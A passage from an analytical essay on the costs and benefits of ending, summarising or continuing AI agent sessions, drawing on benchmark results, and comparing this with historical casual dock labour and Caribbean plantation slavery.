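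Pauses bring back some of the incentive to end a session. Suppose an agent with 200,000 tokens of context waits ten minutes for a client's answer. Its cache expires after five minutes, so its next call costs $2 instead of 4 cents. If the agent had written a 5,000-token briefing before the pause, for 20 cents, a new instance could have read the briefing for 5 cents. An operator who expects a long wait can pay to keep the cache longer, at $16 per million tokens for an hour on Fable 5.2 or $20 per million for twelve hours on GPT-6.2 Astra.

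### What length costs the provider

Retail prices may understate the cost of long sessions. On most of its current models, Anthropic charges the same per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one, but long contexts use more chip memory and slow down text generation. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *You don't need long context* on three models whose weights anyone can download. They ran each model on H100 chips rented at $3.85 per chip-hour and looked for the highest output rate the chips could sustain.

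On GLM 5.2, output cost 3.6 times as much with a maximum context of 256,000 tokens as with 16,000. The ratio was 5.6 on Kimi K2.6 and 7 on Qwen 3 Coder Next. Customers with short sessions may therefore be subsidising those with long ones. If providers compete on price, some will charge less for short sessions, and Haiku 5.5 is already priced this way. An operator who rents chips directly gets the saving regardless of how providers set their prices.

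### Mistakes in long contexts

A cheap long session is poor value if the agent loses track of the work. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested for this with 15 kinds of office task, such as collecting exam dates from emails and course pages into a spreadsheet. They kept the instructions the same but varied how much information the agent could reach through its tools, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each model did 75 tasks at each length, and a script checked whether the final files and records were correct.

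| Model | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

If a client could spot each failure and rerun the task until it succeeded, Opus 4.5 would need about one attempt at 8,000 tokens and three at 128,000. Agents with long contexts forgot instructions and altered facts they had read correctly. They also stopped looking too early, as the amount they explored levelled off at around 96,000 tokens even though there was more and more to find.

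Part of the decline comes from the task itself, since collecting exam dates from hundreds of emails is more work than collecting them from ten. Opus 4.5 could also hold only 200,000 tokens, so the software had to drop the oldest text in the longest runs. Zeng and colleagues found that clearing old tool results and similar methods could raise scores substantially, which suggests that the accumulated text caused some of the decline.

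Models lose less on simpler tests. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models answering questions about documents with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of context. At the longer length, the median model lost 10.4 percentage points and one model lost nothing. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on some tasks of 128,000 tokens, but much worse when the questions became harder at the same length.

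Agents have an extra problem because their context is full of their own earlier attempts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history. Most had lost track of the goal and were stuck in loops. Programming agents reread files they no longer needed and repeated commands that had already failed.

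Newer models perform better with long contexts. On GraphWalks, which tests how well a model can trace connections through a very long list, Agentpedia reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 79.4 with a million tokens of context, compared with 68.1 for the older Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 did better with 256,000 tokens, scoring 91.1. If later models do as well with a million tokens as with 256,000, operators will have one less reason to end sessions early.

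### A working life of one action

The obvious way to avoid long contexts is to end each instance before its context grows long. Belcak and colleagues tried this on six sets of tasks, including programming, research and customer service. When the context reached a set limit, the agent summarized its progress and a new instance continued from the summary. The total limits ranged from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens, depending on the task.

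Accuracy hardly changed. Compared with one uninterrupted session, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy ranged from 3.7 percentage points lower to 5.6 points higher, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 3.3 points lower to 4.4 points higher. For each model, accuracy fell by more than two points in at most five of the 22 combinations of task and limit.

Belcak and colleagues then ended each instance after a single action. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in published software, Opus 4.5 fixed 70.2% this way, compared with 70.0% in uninterrupted sessions, while GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 82.4%, down from 84.4%. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, Opus 4.5 improved by 4.6 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 3.3. These instances are shorter-lived than Hanson's hour-long copies, but each inherits a summary from the one before, whereas 999 of the plumber's copies end without passing one on.

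One estimate is that short contexts cut costs for Opus 4.5 by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8. It assumes that prices reflect the cost of serving each context length, which most price lists don't yet do.

Their uninterrupted runs give some idea of how long sessions last if nobody intervenes. On the programming and command-line tasks, the median session peaked at 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the longest reached 130,000 to 200,000. At 2,000 tokens per call, a 32,000-token session is 16 calls. Splitting it into two sessions of eight calls, each with a 5,000-token briefing, would raise its cached input cost on Fable 5.2 from 37 cents to 46. Most such sessions end because the task is done, and ending them sooner would lose money. The case for ending a session early comes from the minority that run long, and from jobs like those Anthropic describes in *Claude Fable 5.2*, where the model works on an engineering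 problem for days.

### When the earlier steps matter

Weaker agents do worse with a shortened history. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on chains of up to 32 dependent steps, such as keeping several account balances up to date. In one version the model saw the full history, and in another with the same number of steps it saw only recent messages and a record of the current state. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% with the full history and by half with the shortened one.

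Mittal concludes that agents fail because of the number of steps rather than the length of the text. If each step succeeds with probability 0.98, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 13% of the time, whether one instance does all the steps or a hundred instances do one each. Ending an instance doesn't undo a mistake it has already passed on.

The result fits poorly with Belcak and colleagues' findings, but the two studies used very different models. The strongest in Mittal's study included DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, which are much weaker than the Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that Belcak and colleagues used. Belcak and colleagues also let the agent decide what its successor needed to know, and on programming tasks the successor could look at the files. A good summary of half-finished software can be short because the files already contain most of the work.

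Some jobs don't allow a short summary. *AgentLongBench* (2026) tests agents on puzzles that require every earlier clue. At nearly every history length, models that kept the full text beat versions that stored memories separately or searched for relevant passages. One memory system was slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens but fell behind as the history grew. In a simpler example from Belcak and colleagues, an agent watches a long series of coin tosses and must later report the result of one toss. No summary much shorter than the full list is certain to contain that result, although the agent could look it up if the operator kept a log.

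An operator can decide when to end a session by considering how much of what the agent has read its successor would need. After fixing a software fault, an agent leaves behind a corrected file, and its successor needs little else. A lawyer's agent halfway through a negotiation may have read forty messages in which the wording of each concession matters, so it is worth paying a few cents a call to keep that agent going.

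### One agent or several

Unlike the instances described so far, which run one after another, subagents work at the same time. The best-known evidence for using them comes from Anthropic's research assistant. According to the company's 2025 post *How we built our multi agent research system*, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The subagents divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched the companies one by one and failed.

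Anthropic didn't hold spending equal between the single agent and the team. Constellation Research, citing the same post, reports that single agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use explained 80% of the differences in performance. But switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent using multiple AI agents*.

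A team of agents can be worth hiring even if it produces less per dollar than a single agent. Suppose a single agent charges $2 per question and answers 40% of a client's questions, while a team charges $7.50 and answers 76%. If each answer is worth $100, the client nets $38 per question with the single agent and $68.50 with the team. If each answer is worth $10, the client nets $2 with the single agent and 10 cents with the team. The team may also finish sooner: *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* (theaiengineer) reports that three to five subagents working in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

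More recent models still score higher in teams than alone. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* gives Anthropic's figures from June 2026 for BrowseComp, the same test of finding obscure facts. A single instance of the newest model answered 88.0% of questions correctly, and a team answered 93.3%. Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a team. The team missed 44% fewer questions than the single instance with the newer model and 27% fewer with the older one, although the gains in score look small beside 90.2%.

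### The same budget for both

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether teams of agents help when they don't get extra resources. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the simplest, the agents worked separately and the software joined their answers together. In the other three, a lead agent directed the agents, the agents debated with each other, or both. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all, and gave each combination the same maximum number of steps.

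| Type of task | Best team compared with a single agent | Worst team compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 80.8% better | 57% better |
| Web research | 9.2% better | 35% worse |
| Office tasks | 5.6% better | 11% worse |
| Command-line tasks | 1.7% better | 19.2% worse |
| Fixing software | 2.1% worse | 14.9% worse |
| Planning in Minecraft | 39.1% worse | 70.0% worse |

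Overall, teams did 0.3% worse on average. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per combination, so their smaller differences mean little. The contrast between finance and planning is too large to dismiss for that reason.

Dividing the financial tasks by subject helped. One agent could read the news about a merger while a second read the company's filings and a third looked at its operations. The planning tasks involved making objects in the game Minecraft, and dividing them by type of task did not help, as with the programmer who debugs someone else's code. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished in three turns. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took only a moment and every agent could already see the inventory.

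Kim and colleagues also found that teams did less well once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks, because the overhead of coordination then outweighed the remaining room for improvement. If that threshold holds for later models, operators should move work back from teams to single agents as models improve. On BrowseComp, however, Anthropic's teams did better than single agents that were already right more than 80% of the time, though Anthropic may have given the teams more tokens.

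Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect single agents to win on equal budgets. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team writes on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can leave out part of the context but can't add anything to it. An ideal single agent could always write itself the same message and act on that, so it can't do worse than the team.

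The test used questions that require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director. Each system had the same number of tokens for reasoning. With 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% correct, compared with 38.0% for a debate between agents and 37.6% for a chain of agents that each took one step. With 100 tokens, teams did better than a single agent, but that was too few tokens for either to reason usefully. At larger token budgets, a single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

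The inequality assumes an agent that uses its whole context perfectly, and the LOCA-bench scores show how far real agents fall short. Tran and Kiela accept that a team can outperform a single agent whose context has become too long or cluttered. The argument also concerns only information the agent has already seen. Anthropic's subagents could add new information because they read pages the lead agent had never opened.

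### What the agents lose between them

Teams cost more partly because their members duplicate each other's work. Kim and colleagues capped the number of steps, but teams still used 58% to 515% more tokens than single agents. The researchers' measure of overlapping work ranged from 41% to 50%. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which adding agents helped less and less and eventually did harm, as coordination overhead grew and the agents produced similar answers.

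Some repetition is useful because a second agent may catch the first one's mistake, but someone has to compare their work. Kim and colleagues estimated that when the software simply joined the agents' answers together, errors created 17.2 times as much extra work as with a single agent. A lead agent who checked the results reduced this to 4.4 times. Teams failed to finish the work correctly between 1.1 and 1.3 times as often as single agents, a much smaller difference.

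Agents that can't see each other's work may also make incompatible decisions. Suppose one subagent writes the part of a billing program that records prices in dollars, and another writes a part that expects cents. Each part passes its own tests, but customers are billed one-hundredth of what they owe. A single agent would have remembered which unit it chose. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents' beliefs about their surroundings overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

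More messages would reduce such conflicts, but each one costs money both to write and to read. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore counts a message of m tokens as 2m. At Fable 5.2's prices, a 2,000-token report costs 8 cents to write and 2 cents to store in the lead agent's cache. The report is worth the price if the subagent read 100,000 tokens to produce it, because the lead agent would otherwise carry those tokens through the rest of its session. Over 50 more calls, reading them from the cache would cost $1, compared with 2 cents for the report.

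A lead agent can take in only as many reports as fit in its context window, the most text a model can read at once. Anthropic says that in its tests Fable 5.2 could direct hundreds of subagents and sometimes more than a thousand, compared with three to five in 2025. A thousand reports of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100 to write and read, and would be twice as long as the model's million-token window. The lead agent therefore has to ask for reports of well under 1,000 tokens or have other agents summarise them first, which adds another set of messages in which details can be lost.

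## What is kept when a language-model agent ends

A subagent that reads five years of a company's accounts and sends back a one-page report usually leaves only that page behind. Its operator could easily keep the whole context. A context of 200,000 tokens is about a megabyte, and at $27.50 per terabyte for five years, storing it costs about three thousandths of a cent. Storing the emulation in the earlier example for as long would cost $2,750.

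Disk space is therefore too cheap to be a reason to delete a finished agent's text. Having a model reread the text is expensive by comparison, at about $2 with Claude Fable 5.2, and can make the next agent's work worse, so operators usually pass on something shorter. A final report is the cheapest option and is enough if nobody will have further questions. But it leaves out the dead ends and doubts, so a new subagent asked which figures looked suspicious would have to read the accounts again.

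### Summaries that let a job continue

In what developers call compaction, software replaces an agent's context with a summary partway through a job. According to *Slipstream* (2026), Anthropic recommends compacting after 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks, long before the context is full.

Each round of summarising loses information. In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, Waites (2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. The summaries may keep only the sport, so the chatbot loses the fact that should stop it from giving betting tips. An operator can prevent this by pinning the passage, which means copying it unchanged into every new context, but someone has to recognise that the passage will matter.

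*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent can continue a task when a summary replaces its history. The test used 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three earlier attempts. For each task, the researchers interrupted the agent partway through and had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with only as many steps as the original run had left. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

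| Work done before the interruption | Web search, with summary | Software repair, with summary | Software repair, with changed files but no summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

Much of the programming agent's progress was saved in its files, but the search agent's record of the pages it had read and the leads it had ruled out existed only in its context. Interrupting a search late therefore loses more work than interrupting it early.

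Belcak and colleagues found almost no loss from summaries, but the conditions in *CompAct-Bench* were much harsher. A quarter of the way through a programming task, the history averaged only 2,300 tokens, so the summary had to be about 230 tokens long. Few operators would compress such a short history. The agent also had no spare steps to recover what the summary left out.

An agent can make up for a poor summary if it has more steps available. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because the requested length didn't fit the space available. The agents continued with a short fragment of their history, repeated finished work, and took an average of 30 turns per task instead of 22.

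The most recent text is sometimes more useful than a summary of everything. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) looked at points where an agent was about to finish a task. Agents given a short summary finished in 44.6% of samples, compared with 66.6% for agents given the full history and 77.2% for agents given only the latest text, cut to the same length as the summary. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains a model to write summaries it can resume from, and also keeps the last few exchanges word for word.

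### Notes for later jobs

Notes let instances that do different jobs use what an agent has learned. Many programmers write them by hand in a file called AGENTS.md, which every new instance reads before it starts work. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that more than 60,000 open-source projects have such a file. They tested four programming agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less familiar ones.

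When the agents wrote the files, success rates fell by 0.5 and 2 percentage points on the two sets of tasks, which could easily be chance. Costs rose by 20% and 23% because the agents did more exploring and testing. With files written by the projects' own developers, success rates rose by 2.4 points, which could also be chance, and costs rose by about as much as with the agents' files. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the developers' files raised the cost per task from $1.15 to $1.30. If the 2.4-point gain is real and applies to that model, each additional success costs about $6, far less than an hour of a programmer's time.

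Agents generally followed the instructions in the files, so a firm that wants its own naming rules or test procedures followed may find a file worth the money even if it doesn't raise the success rate. The effect on cost is less certain than these figures suggest, because *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study in which such files saved time and tokens.

Notes can help much more when the model lacks a skill. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) tested GPT-6-Astra on robot tasks such as putting a peg in a hole. When the model controlled the robot directly, lessons from earlier attempts raised its success rate from 15.0% to 47.5%. When it used a separately trained movement model, lessons raised the rate only from 22.5% to 25.0%. An operator with a thousand identical robots could give all of them the same lessons, so this kind of experience is no reason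 to keep any one instance.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that notes often get worse when agents keep rewriting them. They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes and let it write lessons from the correct solutions. When it updated its notes after each puzzle, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles after ten rounds. When it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. In ten runs on a wider set of 33 puzzles, accuracy averaged 58.5% without notes and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

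The same thing happened to agents that could inspect, revise and delete their notes while working through a long series of puzzles.

| Model | Accuracy without notes | Best accuracy with notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues found that models grouped together problems that needed different methods, and turned a lesson that held in some cases into a general rule. Later updates built on these mistakes. An operator can fix this cheaply by writing new notes from all the original records at once, unless it has thrown those records away.

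### Searchable stores of past sessions

An operator can also keep records of many sessions and have software find the one most relevant to a new task. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 99 software faults, using records from 300 solved ones. It reduced each record from between 55,000 and 170,000 tokens to about 270, which described where the fault was, its cause, the fix and how the agent checked the result. If a new agent's own attempt failed a test, the agent also saw the code changes from the old session once.

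Over three runs, agents with this store fixed 27.6% of the faults, compared with 24.9% without it. A difference that small could be chance, but the agents also used 17% fewer tokens per task. Together, the two changes meant that each fixed fault took about a quarter fewer tokens. Ordinary summaries of past sessions didn't change the success rate, even when the researchers picked the right session by hand. Full transcripts of the right session didn't help either, and they increased token use by 70%.

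A store's usefulness also depends on how well its search works. REM found the right past session for 68.7% of the tasks, compared with 55.6% for the best existing system and 25.3% for the commercial product Mem0.

Long records can make weaker models perform much worse. In a test of 134 simulated household tasks, *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) gave agents full records of past successes. A small Qwen model's success rate fell from 72.4% to 20.1%, and a larger one's fell from 87.3% to 69.4%. When software first adapted the records to the new task, the larger model reached 93.3%. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) found that rewriting an old record for the new task raised success to 62.3% and used 48.9% fewer tokens than supplying the whole record.

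Records of failures and successes help in different ways. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes a task that required ten pieces of evidence. An agent without memory ran one general search and chose tools that covered 20% of what it needed. Agents with records of past failures or past successes covered 80%, but the agent with failure records took ten turns, while the agent with success records took five.

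Sharing a store also spreads mistakes that would end with one instance if each started with no memory. Suppose an agent enters a refund as a payment and saves the session as an example. Later agents may copy the error and save it again, filling the store with consistent wrong answers. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found this in a driving simulation, where performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs after researchers added errors to the initial records. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how this can also happen with written lessons. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) adds that records of how earlier agents checked their work can make a programming agent too confident in superficial checks.

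### Continuing the same session

The fullest way to keep an instance's experience without changing the model is to continue the same conversation. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) compared this with notes and stores in six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing column names and scores higher the fewer searches it needs, so remembering how the database works helps it answer later questions faster. Halfway through, the tables get new names, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

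The study ran each system with and without its past experience and measured how much of the possible improvement the experience delivered. For example, an agent that scores 40 out of 100 without past experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

| What the agent kept | Model | Share of possible improvement | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
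| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Whole conversation | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Mem0 store | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Lessons updated after each job (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

With both models, agents did worse with notes than with the whole conversation, although at least some of what they had to learn would fit in a short note. In one of the six settings, they had to learn the positions and widths of 13 radio channels, some of which fell silent for long periods. The advantage of a continuing session may therefore come largely from agents' poor judgement about what to write down, and it would shrink if models got better at this. With GPT-5.4, the Mem0 store already matched the full conversation at the same cost, although the margins of error are wide.

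Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, tested two models on series of 100 tasks in law, finance and healthcare, with feedback after each task. Agents that started each task afresh scored an average of 0.469 out of 1. Those that kept the conversation and feedback scored 0.585, and those that also maintained files of reusable instructions scored 0.582. The files usually helped with tasks that had one exact answer, while the conversation alone was usually better for open-ended work. No group had the files without the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain a fresh instance could get from the files alone.

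The gain from keeping the conversation was about 25%. At the token prices in the previous section, that gain would cover the cost of carrying about 50,000 tokens of history if customers paid only what the work cost. For a legal question worth $100 to the client, it would cover far more tokens.

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that experience mainly saved time. They gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems. Most problems had a 30-minute limit. Each agent either continued one session across the whole series or started every problem with a new session and an empty workspace. The continuing agents were ahead by an average of 24 points out of 100 a quarter of the way through the time limit, and by 1.2 points at the deadline.

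Continuing a session clearly improved final results only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 7.6 points. The stronger Claude Opus 5 did 0.9 points worse in a continuing session, but most comparisons were run only once, so a one-point difference means little. An operator who needs a usable answer in eight minutes would therefore do better to keep the old session, but one who can wait half an hour could usually start a new one. The continuing agents also kept their old code, which an operator could leave in a folder for new instances.

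In a separate test, Qin and colleagues started a fresh instance for every problem and gave it cards with lessons from earlier problems. For three of the four models they describe, relevant cards led to better first solutions than cards from unrelated problems, but slowed the search for good solutions overall. The relevant cards did not reliably improve the final result. Written lessons are therefore a poor substitute for a continuing session in this kind of research.

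### Which work favours a lasting agent

Operators have the least reason to continue a session after a software repair, because a 270-token record may be enough to make the next repair cheaper. New instances are also suited to routine tasks with exact answers, if someone checks the instructions those instances inherit.

An agent doing a long search is worth keeping until it finishes, because much of its progress exists only in its context. After that, the client may need only the answer and its sources. Keeping an agent between jobs is most worthwhile when it serves the same client repeatedly and has to work out things nobody has written down. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, sales forecasting showed one of the clearest gains from keeping the conversation. The best system learned almost nothing from its experience of poker or disease studies, so memory was no reason to keep it for those jobs.

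An operator can keep a full conversation without keeping a single agent running. For example, it can save the conversation on Friday and start ten short-lived instances from it on Monday, one for each of the client's questions. The saved conversation then works like the renewed template in Hanson's plumber example. The ten instances can also add what they learn to one shared file, whereas Hanson assumes that nobody can combine the memories of two ems.

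A single continuing agent has an advantage when its jobs must happen in order, as in a negotiation where every message depends on the last. Ten copies of the negotiator would produce ten conflicting offers. Human customers may also want to talk to one agent that remembers all their earlier conversations, although they can't tell whether it is the same instance or a new one that has read the same text.

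### Training what an agent learns into the model

Training on past work changes the model's weights, so later instances benefit from that work without having to read anything. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes ways to reduce this, such as keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones.

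A model trained on one law firm's cases is a new template. Training a separate model for each customer therefore preserves that model, but not its instances. Whether the training is worth the cost depends on how much the customer uses the model. Training that costs $2,000 adds 4 cents to each session for a firm that runs 50,000 sessions, but $20 for one that runs 100, so the smaller firm would do better with notes.

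There is less evidence on how well this works for agents. Asawa and colleagues didn't test training, and the systems in *Continual Learning Exam* all had fixed weights. The exam has 120 jobs, each with five linked assignments, and agents could carry notes from one job to the next. The best system completed 47.67% of the assignments, but the researchers didn't run the same systems with their notes wiped, so we can't tell from this result how much the notes helped.

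### What customers pay to keep

Companies already charge for memory, but usually as part of a larger product. In April 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, starting with paying subscribers. Mem0 and Supermemory sell memory stores to developers. These products show that customers value continuity, but it is hard to tell how much they would pay for memory alone when a subscription also includes a better model. None of these products requires an instance to keep running, because a new instance can read the saved text.

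An operator can resume an ended instance by sending its saved text to the same weights, unless the company that provides the model has withdrawn it. Customers then still have the text but can continue it only with a different model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users could still open their old conversations, but many complained because they missed the way GPT-4o responded. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

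A firm that switches to a new model can keep its notes unchanged, but it would have to retrain any extra weights it had trained for the old one. The notes may be less useful to the new model, however. In the software-repair tests, Chen and colleagues found that records that helped mid-level models could make the strongest ones do worse. A firm that moves to a stronger model should therefore test its old notes before paying for every new instance to read them.

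In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring back a withdrawn model, just as a stored em could be run again after finishing its work. The promise doesn't give customers access in the meantime, since Anthropic would have to keep chips available to run the old model.

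## Casual labour and other markets that treated workers as replaceable

Employers have never been able to copy a person, but many have hired people for a few hours at a time, or worked enslaved people to death and bought others. If the reasoning about short-lived copies is sound, employers should also discard human workers when replacements are cheap and the job needs little that only the present worker knows, and should stop when either condition changes. There is better historical evidence that employers discard workers under these conditions than that they stop when the conditions change. Strikes, revolts and laws did more than prices to end the worst of these practices, and Henry Ford doubled the pay even of workers whose jobs took ten minutes to learn.

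### Half-day hiring on the docks

A Victorian dock company needed thousands of labourers when ships came in and far fewer when they didn't. Henry Mayhew's *London Labour and the London Poor, volume 3* puts the difference between the busiest and slackest times at 2,000 men for the London Dock, 2,500 for the East and West India Docks, 1,200 for St Katharine's and 1,300 for the rest. An easterly wind that kept ships out of the Thames could therefore put 7,000 men out of work at once.

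Each morning, foremen picked as many men as they needed from what Henry Seager's *Social Insurance* calls a "surging crowd". The historian Noel Whiteside writes that a general labourer in dock work, building, gas or clothing might have work for only an hour or half a day.

A man who could stow sugar at one wharf could do it at the next, so a company had little reason to keep any particular man. Letting him go at night didn't lose the company his experience, because he usually came back the next morning. Like the owner of a short-lived copy, the company paid for hours of work and not for rest. Mayhew wrote that the labour market treated such a man as "a human steam-engine" and tried to run him on less fuel. But a docker who worked three days a week still had to eat on the other four, at someone else's expense. An article on casual hiring from the LSE describes these workers as living hand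 to mouth and perpetually reliant on public funds.

William Beveridge, who later designed much of Britain's welfare state, analysed the system in a 1909 book. According to Komine (2017), he changed its title while drafting it from *The Unemployed* to *Unemployment: A Problem of Industry*, which moved the blame from the men to the way employers hired them. One of the book's main ideas is the reserve of labour. Suppose ten wharves each need 100 men on an ordinary day and 150 on a busy one, and no more than two are ever busy at once. If each wharf keeps its own crowd at the gate, 1,500 men wait for work. If all ten hired through one office, 1,100 would be enough. The extra 400 get just enough work to keep them coming back, and their presence keeps everyone's earnings low. Beveridge thought it better to have one man on a living wage than two on half of one, so he wanted labour exchanges that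 would give regular work to fewer men.

No wharf had a reason to make this change alone, because if it sent its surplus men away it would lose the extra labour they provided on busy days, while the poor rates bore most of the cost of keeping them alive. The official statistics reflected the employers' view. When the MP George Lansbury asked in 1911 how many people worked on London's docks and wharves, the minister replied that an average of 14,384 had worked there each day in January, but he couldn't say how many individuals that was (Hansard, 1911).

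Protests by the dockers and their neighbours had already made them harder to ignore. In *Victorian London*, a review of Gareth Stedman Jones's *Outcast London* (1971), Kiernan describes how a meeting of the unemployed in early 1886 led to looting and several days of panic. In August 1889 the dockers stopped the whole port, and within five weeks they had won sixpence an hour and a minimum hire of four hours. But in 1911 Lansbury was still asking whether foremen were hiring men for an hour at a time.

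Regular employment took another half-century. Ernest Bevin, a dockers' leader who became minister of labour during the Second World War, made registration compulsory. From 1947 a national scheme, run jointly by employers and unions, limited the number of registered dockers and paid them for turning up even when there was no work, but employers could still hire by the half-day. An official inquiry under Lord Devlin found that between 1947 and 1955 the docks lost four times as many days per worker to strikes as the coal mines. In 1965 it proposed that every docker should have a regular employer. In return, dockers would have to give up their restrictive practices (Paul Foot, Marxists' Internet Archive). Casual hiring ended in the ports covered by the scheme on 18 September 1967, according to Hansard (1969).

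Labour was scarce in post-war Britain, so replacements had become more expensive, as the proposition requires. But half-day hiring survived twenty years of nearly full employment, and it took a strong union, an expensive run of strikes and the government to end it. The change was also incomplete, since the 1947 scheme covered 84 of the 319 ports that employed dockers, including all the largest. Felixstowe, then too small to include, grew into a serious competitor of London. Meanwhile, containers were replacing much of the work, and LSE research suggests they severely affected dock employment. After Parliament abolished the scheme in 1989, some redundant dockers returned to the quays as temporary labour.

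### Buying people instead of supporting families

Many sugar planters in the British Caribbean decided that buying new people was cheaper than supporting families, even though they enslaved people for life and so had a strong financial reason to consider the cost of losing them. Spartacus Educational's *John Newton* quotes Newton, a slave-ship captain who later campaigned against the trade, on what a planter in Antigua had told him. The planters had compared giving people moderate work and plenty of food with straining them to the utmost and then buying others, and had decided that the second was "much the cheaper". On several estates, people seldom lived more than nine years.

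Newton's account was secondhand, but population figures support it. Sheridan (1983), in *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808*, calculates that traders brought about 575,000 people to Jamaica during the eighteenth century, excluding those shipped on to other colonies, while the island's enslaved population grew by only about 250,000. Most of the 325,000 difference is due to deaths exceeding births. According to Discovering Bristol's *The plantation economy*, one in three new arrivals died within three years.

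The planters' calculations favoured buying adults over raising children because they left out the cost of raising those adults. A child born on an estate needed food for years before doing much work, the mother worked less in the meantime, and many children died. When a planter bought an adult, a family in Africa had already borne all those costs without being paid. Sheridan (1985), in *African and Afro-West Indian medicine*, considers the low price of imported people probably the main reason deaths exceeded births.

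The losses were not inevitable under slavery. By Sheridan's figures, the United States received about 6% of the Africans traders carried to the Americas, but held about a quarter of the Americas' enslaved population in 1825. Morgan (2006), in *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834*, attributes the low birth rate to poor food and the harsh routine of sugar work. About half the enslaved women in the British Caribbean had no children in the mid-eighteenth century, compared with a tenth in the United States. Mothers had little time outside estate work to care for their children.

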